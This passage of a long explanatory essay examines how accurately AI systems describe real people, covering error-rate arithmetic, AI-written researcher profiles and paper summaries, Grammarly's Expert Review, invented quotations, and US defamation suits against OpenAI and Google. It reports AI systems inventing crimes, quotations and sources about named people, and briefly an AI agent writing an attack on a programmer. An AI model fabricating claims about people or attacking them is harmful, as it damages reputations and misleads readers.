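Google said the study had "serious holes", as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports. It objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. Webb answers the first point fairly well, because Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their original results on a version of the test that Google has corrected. The second objection stands, and it matters here because a trivia question with one settled answer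 is a poor substitute for a search on a local builder's name.

### From single claims to whole profiles

A low error rate per claim can still leave a large share of profiles with a mistake in them. Suppose a company publishes 10,000 profiles of 25 claims each, and every claim has a 98% chance of being right, whatever happens with the others. The chance that a profile has no errors is

0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60

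so about 4,000 of the 10,000 people would find at least one false statement about themselves. The 98% is a realistic figure, as it falls between OpenAI's two results for gpt-5-thinking. At the 99% that the model reached with search, about 2,200 profiles would contain an error. At the 96.3% it reached without search, about 6,100 would.

In practice, errors in a profile are not independent. If the system has confused two people with the same name, many of its claims will be wrong together. This doesn't change the expected total, since 2% of 250,000 claims is 5,000 errors however they are distributed, but it does change how many of the 10,000 people are affected. That number could range from 200, if every claim in their profiles were wrong, to 5,000, if no profile had more than one error.

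Errors probably cluster, so fewer than 4,000 people would be affected, but their profiles would contain more errors on average. Suppose that half the people are well known and the system gets 99.5% of claims about them right, compared with 96.5% for the rest. The average is still 98%, but about 3,500 profiles contain an error instead of 4,000. Errors affect 12% of the well-known people and 59% of the others. If a company advertised its 98% average, the lesser-known people would learn very little about their own risk.

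The multiplication can also allow for claims that depend on each other. For each claim, Emmenegger and colleagues use the chance that it is right given that all the earlier ones are. For example, once a system has correctly established which Jeffery Battle it is describing, it is more likely to get his occupation right. Multiplying these conditional chances gives the probability that the whole biography is true. But they are hard to estimate, and Emmenegger and colleagues say that the confidence scores available in practice are far from accurate enough. They use real biographies with labelled errors to decide how high a score to require.

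### Little-known people, serious errors and omissions

All of these tests need a reliable record to check against, and most people don't have a public one. The FActScore biographies are about people with Wikipedia articles, and the 524 computer scientists are people whose facts somebody had already collected. Renze could audit her own life because she had written two memoirs about it. The published rates are therefore probably too optimistic for people with little public record, if models have less information about them. A system that declines to answer would be an exception. When Emmenegger and colleagues required greater accuracy, their system could meet the requirement for people the model had little information about only by answering that it did not know who they were.

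The tests also count all errors equally, however serious they are. Getting the date Hamming joined Bell Labs wrong by a year counts as one false claim, and so does calling Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer. A 1% error rate could consist entirely of wrong dates or entirely of invented convictions. Averaging across a single text can also understate serious errors, as it would have for Charlie Savage's Grokipedia entry, which combined an accurate basic biography with a largely fictional section on controversies.

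OpenAI separates major errors from minor ones for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which cover all kinds of subjects. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, and the average answer made about seven and a half claims. If the errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one, but OpenAI found a major error in only 4.8% of answers. Some of that gap may be due to errors clustering in the same answers, but much of it could be minor errors, which the 4.8% leaves out. A similar split for biographies would be useful, provided that someone judged seriousness from the point of view of the person described, because an error that seems minor to a reader, such as a wrong employer, may be major for somebody applying for a job.

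These scores barely reflect omissions. *OpenFActScore* notes that the method measures how much of what a model wrote is right, but does not automatically measure how much it left out. A model that wrote one safe sentence about each person could score 100%. Developers can also raise the score by deleting every doubtful claim. Emmenegger and colleagues tested an existing method that does this and found that strict settings made the biographies less complete and less helpful.

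Leaving something out can also make a true statement misleading. A profile might state that prosecutors charged a doctor with fraud in 2015 but omit that a jury acquitted her a year later. If each claim is checked separately, the profile gets full marks because every claim is true. So does an accurate profile that spends four of its five sentences on one dispute in a thirty-year career. Checking claims separately ignores their order and proportion, which do much to shape a reader's impression. To measure that impression, researchers would have to ask readers what they believed about the doctor after reading her profile and compare their answers with the full record.

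## How well do AI systems report a person's work, words and views?

A profile can get every date in a scientist's career right and still misdescribe her research. It is usually harder to check what someone studies, said or believes than where they were born, because people can disagree about what an accurate description would be. AI systems now describe people's work, words and views in research profiles, summaries of papers, news articles and software that gives advice under well-known names, and people named in each of these have found errors.

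### Profiles of researchers

Universities want a current page on what each researcher studies, but many researchers are too busy to maintain one. In *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model could write these pages from published papers. They gathered the publications of 595 faculty members at Columbia University's medical centre. Only 167 of these researchers (28%) had written their own profile that the team could use for comparison.

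OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote two profiles of each researcher. One summarised the abstracts of papers from the past decade on which the researcher was among the leading or senior authors. The other drew only on those papers' subject terms, the standard labels that PubMed, a medical research database, uses to index them.

Four senior members of the team then rated the profiles of 18 researchers, with three raters for each text. They did not ask the 18 researchers to rate the descriptions of themselves. The study's supplementary tables list 54 ratings for each kind of profile, which add up as follows:

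| Ratings out of 54 | Self-written | From subject terms | From abstracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall impression good or excellent | 54 | 42 | 6 |
| Accuracy good or excellent | 54 | 37 | 21 |
| Accuracy poor or very poor | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The raters gave the self-written profiles the top mark for accuracy every time. They saw the three texts in random order but still correctly identified the self-written profile as human in 52 of 54 cases. They may have marked it generously, since a person's own account of their interests seems accurate almost by definition.

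That can't explain the gap between the two AI versions, because the raters almost always recognised both as AI-written. The model did worse when it had more information. Raters found most of the profiles based on abstracts too detailed, and a long list of everything a researcher has worked on can make it hard to tell what the research is about.

The study's published example is the lab of its last-named author, Chunhua Weng. The lab's own profile describes its work as clinical research informatics, including software to find patients who qualify for medical trials. It mentions COVID-19 once, as the subject of trials whose entry criteria the lab has worked to improve. According to the profile based on subject terms, the researcher "mainly focused on understanding the behavioral and psychological mechanisms related to COVID-19". A second sentence, about her methods, does mention medical informatics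 and health records.

The model's instructions probably caused much of this error. The team divided each researcher's subject terms into health topics and methods, and asked the model for one sentence about each group. The sentence on health had to begin "This researcher mainly focused on". A paper about recruiting patients for COVID-19 trials could carry the label "COVID-19", and so could a paper by a virologist. The model received the labels but not the papers, and had to present whatever the labels suggested as the researcher's main focus. Every label could still have been correct, and a fact-checker would have found each topic somewhere in the researcher's publications.

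GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, which the team chose partly because it was cheap and fast, so these ratings are a poor guide to current models. A newer model would probably turn the abstracts into a better-organised profile. It would have more trouble getting the COVID-19 sentence right from the same labels and opening words, because neither contains the fact that her interest was in the trials.

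Liang and colleagues also argue that researchers describe their work using ideas that AI misses. As evidence, they count 192 subject terms that appear only in the self-written profiles. But these terms include "Boston", "jaw", "friends" and "hope", which makes the count weaker evidence than it first appears. Their comparison of meaning is more useful. A paraphrase of the self-written profiles scored 0.85 for similarity to the originals, while the two AI versions scored 0.54 and 0.56. The AI profiles clearly described the researchers differently from how they described themselves, but a similarity score doesn't measure which description was better.

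The raters often disagreed about accuracy too. One rated a researcher's AI-written profile excellent, while the other two rated it poor. A factual error such as a wrong birth year would be unlikely to divide them this way. Someone has to decide which parts of a career matter most, and 428 faculty members had no usable profile of their own to base that decision on.

### Summaries of papers

An error about a single paper may do more damage than one about a long career, because one wrong number can discredit the whole paper. In September 2024, Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student, published her first journal article as lead author, on the radioactive particles left by British atomic tests off Western Australia in the 1950s. Her team collected 11 seabed samples and divided ten of them into 50 batches. With the eleventh, a control, that made 51 measurements.

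In March 2025 she found an AI-written set of questions and answers on the article's web page, just below the abstract. It described the study as based on three measurements. According to Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025), the system had apparently confused her methods with those of earlier research that she cited. Nearly every scientific paper describes other people's studies as well as its own, so a system that summarises one has to track whose methods each passage describes. Copilot may have made a similar mistake with Martin Bernklau, the German court reporter, if it treated his articles about criminals as being about him.

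Williams-Hoffman said that if a paper in her field had analysed only three samples, she would "toss it". The publisher, Elsevier, had not told her about the questions and answers, so she did not know how long the error had been there. She needed several weeks and many messages to get it corrected. Elsevier later deleted the whole section, again without telling her. A colleague who studies bushfires found similar mistakes in an AI summary of one of his papers, and said the journal's editorial department never replied to him.

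Elsevier answered that the feature was a short test with human oversight, that it had clearly labelled the text as AI-generated, and that it had linked to the sources so that readers could check it. The summary was easy to check because it appeared on the paper's own page, but people read summaries to decide whether to read the paper. A reader who believed that this paper rested on three measurements would have had a good reason not to read it.

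Overstatement is harder to spot than a wrong number. Suppose scientists find that a drug relieved pain in 60 adults over six weeks, and a summary of their study reads "the drug relieves pain". The summary omits the limits they put on their finding, and a reader may blame them for a claim they took care not to make. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work, including a study in which Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of scientific abstracts and articles with the original texts and with digests written by experts. They found that the AI summaries tended to exaggerate claims and overgeneralise. The review also describes a test on medical evidence in which AI summaries sometimes overstated the results and sometimes made them vaguer.

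### Whether readers notice

Akpinar and colleagues also ran their own experiment on how far readers trust AI-written research summaries. They took 150 machine-learning papers from before the release of ChatGPT, so the original abstracts were very likely the authors' own words. For each paper, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote a new abstract from the full text and also edited the original one. The researchers told the model to assume it was the paper's author.

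The 69 participants all had some background in the field, and most held or were working towards a doctorate. Half of them learned how each abstract had been written, and the others had to guess. The guesses were as follows:

| How the abstract was written | Guessed AI-written | Guessed human-written | Guessed human-written, AI-edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By AI | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| By the authors | 3 | 14 | 15 |
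| By the authors, edited by AI | 4 | 11 | 18 |

Only 35 of the 98 guesses were right, about what chance would produce with three options. Readers took 20 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts for the authors' own work. One participant thought an AI-written abstract came from "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem".

Readers also made the opposite mistake, suspecting AI involvement in 18 of the 32 abstracts that the authors had written alone. One reader suspected it because the abstract gave no results, and another because the phrases seemed needlessly complicated. Such mistakes can give an author too much or too little credit for the writing.

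Participants also rated how far they trusted each abstract and the research behind it, on a scale from −2 to 2. Those who had to guess how the abstracts had been written gave the AI-written ones an average of about 0.51 and the authors' own about 0.38, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. Those who knew gave the AI-written abstracts an average of 0.54 and the authors' own 0.78. Disclosure hardly changed the average for AI-written abstracts, although Akpinar and colleagues conclude that it raises trust even in text written entirely by AI. The increases were larger for abstracts that a person had written, with or without AI editing.

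Participants did not have to read the papers, so these ratings measure whether an abstract seemed trustworthy, not whether it was accurate. A fluent abstract that reported three measurements instead of 51 might have scored just as well. The participants were also machine learning experts reading about their own field. The general public would probably be no better at telling an author's words from a model's, although the experiment did not test that.

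### Advice under real people's names

A summary starts from something the person wrote, but AI systems can also put people's names on comments they did not write. In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly launched a paid feature called Expert Review, which commented on users' drafts under the names of real people, including the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the journalist Kara Swisher, less famous academics and some people who had died. None of those listed appears to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026).

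The journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026. Her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), describes how the feature worked. After uploading a draft, a user saw the message "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" with a short biography. Comments such as "Sharpen the opening" then appeared with her name beside particular passages. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by her, and a button let the user insert sample text into the draft.

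Angwin alleges that Grammarly analysed her published work and drew its own conclusions about the advice she would give. There is good reason to doubt that this can work, because her articles are finished prose and show little of what she would tell another writer about a draft. Mayur Joshi, who studies information systems at the University of Ottawa, similarly argues that published texts show how an expert writes but leave out most of the judgement behind the writing, such as how the expert framed the problem and what standards she applied.

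Angwin said the edits "were making the sentences worse, more complex", according to LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026). She adds in her complaint that a user who followed the advice and got a bad grade might blame her.

She learned about the feature from another journalist. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, Casey Newton described finding himself among the experts and reported that the company would let people opt out. It set up an email address for opt-out requests but did not contact the people it had named, which PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* criticizes. Such an opt-out protects only people who already know they have a reason to use it, and the dead can't use it.

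Superhuman switched the feature off on the day Angwin sued. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, acknowledged "valid critical feedback" from experts who felt that it had misrepresented their voices. He promised to redesign it so that they could control how, or whether, it represented them. But in a statement quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, he said that the legal claims were "without merit" and that the company would fight them.

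Mehrotra has defended the use of names as attribution. "If your work is used, should you be attributed? Yes, I think you should," he told an interviewer quoted in the article *Sloppelgängers*. This is a good argument for citing Angwin's book beside an idea taken from it, because readers can check the book for it, but a poor one for putting her name beside a new comment on a stranger's draft. Users can't look that comment up anywhere, and her name makes it seem more authoritative than the same words from a nameless program.

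Grammarly also stated in a disclaimer, quoted in Defector's *Vindicated at last in my years long loathing of Grammarly*, that the references to experts were for information only and did not indicate any endorsement. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that using the names "implies endorsement or participation that was never agreed to". Kaag has a stake in a different approach, having recorded 30 hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for Rebind, a company whose chatbot quotes contracted experts word for word. This takes far more time per expert than Grammarly's method, but a user can be sure that Kaag said what the chatbot attributes to him.

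### A lawsuit that does not depend on falsehood

Angwin relies mainly on the right of publicity. New York's Civil Rights Law prohibits using a living person's name for advertising or trade without written consent. Under California's common law, as her complaint sets it out, she has to show four things:

- Superhuman used her identity.
- It did so to its own advantage.
- She did not consent.
- She suffered an injury.

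Neither rule requires her to show that the comments were false or bad. She could make the same claim even if Grammarly had imitated her perfectly, so she does not have to prove what advice she would have given to thousands of people whose drafts she has never seen. The injuries she alleges are mainly that she lost control over the commercial use of her name and was not paid for it. Such permission has a market price, since the PC Gamer writer says that another AI company later offered $2,000 to do much the same thing.

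An earlier ruling gives her some support. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, accused Lovo of using AI to make and sell copies of their voices (Oetken 2025, *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*). Lovo asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss all of their claims. It argued that New York's law did not cover digital replicas of living people, because the state had recently added a protection for replicas of the dead (Mondaq, *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*). The court disagreed and let the publicity claims continue. It also allowed the contract and consumer protection claims, but dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims (Tushnet 2025, *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*).

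At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not find that Lovo had done anything wrong. A copied voice also differs from a name attached to new text. Superhuman can argue that "inspired by" told users where the ideas came from, an argument that a company selling a cloned voice could not easily make. David Fewer, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, says such a phrase may not be enough under Canadian consumer law, because the test is the general impression users get.

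Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent. She says there are at least hundreds of them. A court would have to approve that group first. The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl in the same Manhattan court. In June 2026, Law360's page *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed news of the filing but no ruling.

Even if she wins, the theory may not help many of the other people described here. It suits a paid product that uses names to attract customers. Elsevier did not use Williams-Hoffman's name to sell anything when it misreported her methods, and she objected to the error itself.

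### Invented quotations and references

In October 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, set up an AI agent to search its Google alerts for news stories that cited its work. Within about a week the agent was finding statements that the centre's director, Emily Bell, had never made. Columbia Journalism Review's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) lists several.

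A site called Berawang News quoted "Dr. Emily Bell" as saying, on the launch of Grokipedia, that AI might transform the way people share information but "raises questions about accountability and ethics". The quotation was invented, and two other sites also attributed invented quotations about Grokipedia to her. Anyone could learn from a biography that Bell has no doctorate, but the quotation is harder to challenge because it is the kind of thing a professor of journalism might say.

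The sites also used false bylines. Berawang News credited its article to a John M. Anderson who had worked for the *Washington Post* and Politico. The real John Anderson did work for both but has no connection with the site. Another site published dozens of articles a day under the name of the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour, on subjects from football to the price of Bitcoin. The Tow Center had no reason to think any of these sites had many readers, although one widely shared article could bring them many. The center found the sites only because it was already monitoring the news for its own name, which few people do.

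Invented quotations appear in more reputable places too. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a $439,000 report on welfare rules for the Australian government. Academics found that it cited works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment, according to the AI Incident Database's *Academics* page. Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI, issued a corrected version and returned part of the money. The database names three scholars among those harmed. A false reference credits a scholar with research they never did and may make them look like the source of a claim they reject. But it is fairly easy to expose, because a real publication should appear in a library catalogue or on its publisher's website.

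In February 2026 an AI agent wrote an attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh, and Ars Technica's article about it included invented quotations attributed to him. The quotations were easier to refute than the attack because anyone could compare them with his blog post. An attack on someone's decision usually includes claims about their reasons, which no document can settle in the same way.

### Why a false view is hard to disprove

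A birth certificate can show that a birth date is wrong, but to show that she never said something, Bell would need a record of everything she has said, in lectures, interviews and private conversations as well as in print. Charlie Savage had the same problem when he tried to show Grok that an event in his Grokipedia entry never happened. The problem is greatest for people who often speak in public, because they have had so many chances to make the remark.

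A vague attribution is harder to disprove than a specific one, so an AI system that writes vaguely about somebody's views is less exposed to correction than one that quotes and cites them. "She wrote in her blog post of 3 March that the launch was reckless" can be checked by reading the post. "She said that the launch was reckless" could refer to any occasion. "She is critical of the launch" doesn't attribute particular words to her, so she would have to show that her opinions, taken together, don't amount to criticism. Grammarly's "inspired by" is vaguer still, since almost any sensible comment on a draft could be inspired by an experienced editor.

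Views also change. A scientist may have doubted a theory in a 2015 paper and accepted it in a 2022 paper. A profile that says she "doubts" the theory would be out of date, even though it has a real source. To correct it, she would have to persuade the publisher that the later paper replaced the earlier one, and a system that counts sources might find more pages about her old position.

Claims about motives are harder to check, because there may be no record of the motive. Suppose an AI-written profile states that a software project's maintainer rejects AI-written code because he fears for his job. The project's records would show that he rejected the code and perhaps the reason he gave at the time. Anyone who believes the profile can still say he was hiding his real reason. He knows his motives better than anyone else does, but he also has an obvious interest in denying bad ones.

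Denied quotations raise the same doubt, because people who regret a remark sometimes claim they never made it. A reporter can't accept every denial, so the fair response is to ask whoever published the quotation for its source. The publisher should find this easy, since a real quotation has an occasion and usually a recording, a document or a witness. Berawang News presumably could not have named any of these. A publisher that asked for the source of every quotation before printing it would catch most invented ones without having to investigate what the person thinks.

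An invented quotation can also express a view that the person holds. Bell may well agree that AI raises questions about accountability. If asked whether the sentence was accurate, she could reasonably answer that she believed it but had never said it. A form with a single box for "accurate" couldn't record that distinction.

Many of these errors are not defamatory either. Defamation generally requires a false statement that would make other people think worse of the person. A bland remark about ethics would not do that to a professor of journalism, and saying that a medical informatics researcher studies the psychology of COVID-19 would not normally harm her reputation. The claim that Williams-Hoffman's study rested on three measurements is more serious because it suggests poor science, but it is about her paper and only indirectly about her.

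One false attribution can wrong two people. Grokipedia, for example, falsely credited a *National Review* writer with an accusation against Savage. Savage could say that the accusation damaged his reputation, but the writer might struggle to show any damage, because it is ordinary for a political writer to criticize another journalist harshly.

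## When is a company liable for a false description under United States law?

Someone harmed by a false AI-written description would usually sue for defamation, which is called libel when the statement is written. By late 2025 no American court had awarded damages over AI-written text, according to Lauren Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. In 2026 two judges let cases against Google continue, but neither decided that Google had defamed anyone.

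### What the person has to prove

The rules differ between states, but the person suing generally has to prove that the company made a false statement of fact about them, published it to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm. AI-written text complicates all four requirements.

A statement counts as factual only if a reasonable reader would take it that way. AEI, an American think tank, gives the example of the Reverend Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim against *Hustler* magazine over a parody suggesting that he preached while drunk. AI companies argue that their warnings about mistakes similarly keep reasonable readers from taking a chatbot's answers as fact. But a chatbot's false answers look the same as its true ones, so readers cannot recognise them by their absurdity, as they can a parody.

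Publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject. If Arve Hjalmar Holmen had been the only person to see ChatGPT's story about him, an American court would probably have found no publication. A newspaper has circulation figures, but a chatbot writes each answer separately, and usually only the company has records of who received what. OpenAI has argued that answering a user is not publication, because its terms describe ChatGPT as a tool that assists users.

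The law has two main standards of fault. Private individuals generally have to prove at least negligence, which means that the publisher took less care than a reasonably skilled publisher would have. Public figures have to prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A magazine that names the wrong man in a story about fraud because nobody checked is probably negligent, but it did not act with actual malice unless somebody there knew about the mistake or seriously suspected it.

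Actual malice requires a person with a state of mind. Adams (2026), the Delaware judge in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, writes that the plaintiff must ultimately prove that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, those individuals would be a reporter and an editor, but at an AI company, usually nobody sees the AI's sentence before the user does. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh points out in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that the company, not the AI, must have the knowledge. Negligence doesn't require anyone to have known about the sentence, but it requires evidence of what a careful AI company would have done.

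Some states presume harm when a false statement accuses someone of a crime, a rule called defamation per se. Even in those states, the US Constitution requires proof of actual malice before a court can presume damages for a statement on a matter of public concern. When harm is not presumed, the person needs evidence of actual harm, such as a cancelled contract or emotional distress.

### Walters v. OpenAI

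On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation, sued the attorney general of Washington state, Robert Ferguson, over his office's investigation of it. Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun news site AmmoLand.com and sat on the foundation's board, received a press release with a link to the complaint. OpenAI, a party to the lawsuit that followed, gives the fullest account of what Riehl did next in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024).

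Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. In a new conversation, he gave ChatGPT only the complaint's web address and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT answered that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary in which Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's founder, was suing Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, for defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody in it had accused him of anything.

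The model had little chance of getting this right because it had limited information about events after 2021 and the foundation had filed the complaint that same day. After it failed to open the link, the only accurate response was that it could not answer.

Riehl had several reasons to doubt ChatGPT's account. A line under the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He had accepted OpenAI's terms of use twice, the second time that same day, when he bought a subscription. He had seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional" answers before. He also had the real complaint, and he told ChatGPT during the conversation that its account was completely false. Within about an hour and a half, he had confirmed that it was.

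Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In January 2024 the Gwinnett County Superior Court let his case continue without giving reasons (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*). The case then went through discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence and question witnesses under oath. In May 2025 the court gave OpenAI summary judgment, a decision without a trial, available when the undisputed facts allow only one result. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), lists three grounds for the decision.

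The court's first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. It relied on the general warnings, on ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link, and on Riehl's admission that he knew the answer was false. Few readers are in that position. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a short biography of Walters, with no court document to check it against, would have had only the general warnings.

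The second ground was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. He argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because OpenAI knew it would make false statements. The court replied that this would be strict liability, which applies however careful a company has been. It also held that Walters was a public figure on the subject of gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice. Because he had not shown negligence, he could not meet this higher standard.

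The law professor Eric Goldman thought the lawsuit was terrible, but he sees a problem with measuring OpenAI against its industry. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he writes that OpenAI essentially sets the standard, so it will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. A better-prepared plaintiff could look for other evidence, such as the large differences in how often OpenAI's own models guess.

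The third ground was damages. Walters admitted under oath that the answer had not harmed him, and the court held that this rebutted any presumption of harm. Georgia law also denies punitive damages to anyone who did not first ask for a correction or retraction, and Walters had not.

Walters would have lost on the third ground alone, so his case is weak evidence of what would happen to someone who had lost a job because of a chatbot's answer. The decision also came from a state trial court, so other courts can consider it but do not have to follow it.

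### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His *Complaint* (2025) alleges that people who asked Google's AI products about him received an "outrageously false" biography. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July 2026.

Adams lists 22 outputs, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. According to them, Starbuck had been accused of raping a minor, had abused an ex-wife (who does not exist), and had pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment after shooting a man in the leg. Four placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Starbuck also alleges that the AI invented sources for its claims. Google does not contend that any of the 22 is true.

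In December 2023 Starbuck posted on X about false statements by Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which had tied him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him that day, but in February 2024 she told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck then sent written notices to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 outputs came after these notices, and the first came two days after the second notice.

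All of this comes from Starbuck's complaint, which the judge had to take as true on a motion to dismiss. Such a motion is unusually easy to survive in Delaware, because the plaintiff's success only has to be possible. Federal courts set a higher standard and require the claim to be plausible.

This leniency affected the ruling on publication. Starbuck could not list the people who had read the 22 statements, so he relied partly on an "admission" generated by Google's AI that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google objected that he could not call the AI unreliable throughout his complaint and then rely on it for this number. Adams answered that the AI might keep such a count and have reported it correctly, and that at this stage she had to resolve the doubt in Starbuck's favour. She inferred that at least some of those users had received the 22 statements.

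The number is probably worthless as evidence. A chatbot does not normally have access to records of other people's conversations, so it may invent a figure when asked how many people it has misled. The seven digits make the number look exact, just as the dissertation titles invented for Adam Kalai looked real. The AI's other alleged admission, that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, is probably worthless too. Starbuck can now ask for Google's own records in discovery, which would be much better evidence on both points.

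Starbuck also describes two people who approached him in 2025. A woman asked whether the assault allegations she had seen in a Google AI tool were true, and a Google AI tool had led the other person to believe that he had joined the Capitol riot. Adams accepted this as publication even though Starbuck did not name them. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that they would have to be named and testify later in the case.

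Google relied heavily on *Walters*, which Adams called "inapposite". The Georgia court had ruled after discovery, when it knew exactly what Riehl had seen and thought. Starbuck's complaint does not mention a disclaimer, and Adams declined to consider the disclaimers Google described because she could not tell which users had seen which warning. Delaware law also does not require proof that the reader believed the statement. On fault, Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known about the false answer, but Starbuck alleges that he told Google about the problem before the 22 outputs appeared.

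Google can raise its disclaimers again once there is evidence about them, so Adams has not necessarily rejected the Georgia court's reasoning. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on that question. Starbuck's case has now survived a motion to dismiss, as Walters's did in January 2024, sixteen months before he lost.

About six months before he sued Google, Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the Capitol attack, Claims Journal reports. Meta settled, so no court decided whether it was liable, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company.

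### Keene and Wolf River

James Keene, whose story is dramatised in the television series *Black Bird*, went to prison for dealing drugs and later helped the FBI by befriending a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, in another prison. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's search summaries described him as serving a life sentence without parole, citing Wikipedia, and later added that the sentence was for murdering three women. He says the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. Hall is serving a life sentence, so Google's system may have confused the two men. Copilot seems to have similarly confused the court reporter Martin Bernklau with the defendants he wrote about.

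*Google* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's, reports that Google told the federal court in Illinois that ordinary users would not believe its summaries conveyed facts, because of the disclaimers. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case continue. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge found the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Keene counts as a public figure for this dispute, so he has to prove actual malice.

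In an amended complaint filed on 14 October, he says that he complained to Google at least three times in 2025, beginning on 27 May, and that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI. He also lists newer summaries. One from 15 June 2026 again described him as serving life without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina. Others, from July and September, called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". These are allegations, and Google had not yet answered them when Bot Mutiny published its report the day after he filed.

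If Keene can prove that the June summary appeared, it will probably be his best evidence, because it repeats a claim that Google had allegedly apologised for a year earlier. The later summaries are harder for him to use. Keene says that he never sold guns and was never a kingpin, but he did deal drugs, so Google could argue that "kingpin" only exaggerates something true. The amount he wants is unclear. He asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of the complaint, but later for "$250.000.000", with full stops instead of commas.

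Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have better evidence of harm. It says it lost contracts after a Google summary falsely named it as a defendant in a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. A customer who cancelled after reading the summary could testify that Google published the statement, that the customer believed it and that it cost the company money, whereas Walters had no such witness. As a local contractor, Wolf River can also reasonably argue that it is not a public figure, in which case it would need to prove only negligence.

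So far, though, the reported rulings in the case are about which court should hear it. Google moved the case to federal court, and Wolf River asked in July 2025 to have it sent back, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The federal court has since returned it to Minnesota's state courts because Google missed a deadline, Volokh reports in *Large Libel Models*, a collection of his posts at Reason. He has counted at least nine American lawsuits over AI-written libel.

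### Whether a warning is enough

Google and OpenAI both argue that a reader who has seen a warning cannot reasonably take an AI-written answer as fact. Goldman writes that if courts accepted this argument for general warnings, such lawsuits would be moot, because every major developer publishes one. AEI sees a benefit in the *Walters* decision because it gives companies a reason to be open about their products' faults.

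Volokh argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know it carries a considerable risk of error. For example, a newspaper that prints a rumour can ruin someone's reputation even if it adds that the rumour may be false. He also quotes a warning OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 that hallucinations "can become more dangerous as models become more truthful", because users learn to trust the model.

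Volokh has the better argument about general warnings. Google's summaries answered 91% of questions correctly in the AI company Oumi's test, so a reader can reasonably believe one. The warning below a summary is the same whether the summary is right or wrong, so it gives the reader no reason to doubt that particular summary. Inforrm, a media law blog, also expects the reasoning in *Walters* to become harder to sustain as people rely more on AI. Developers advertise their products as useful for finding things out, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no reasonable person would believe their output.

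ChatGPT's specific warning that it could not open the link gave Riehl a strong reason to distrust the summary that followed. A court could accept that part of *Walters* and still hold that a standard disclaimer at the bottom of the screen does not protect a company from liability. Such a ruling would also encourage developers to make their systems indicate when they have not found or read a source, which helps readers more than a general disclaimer.

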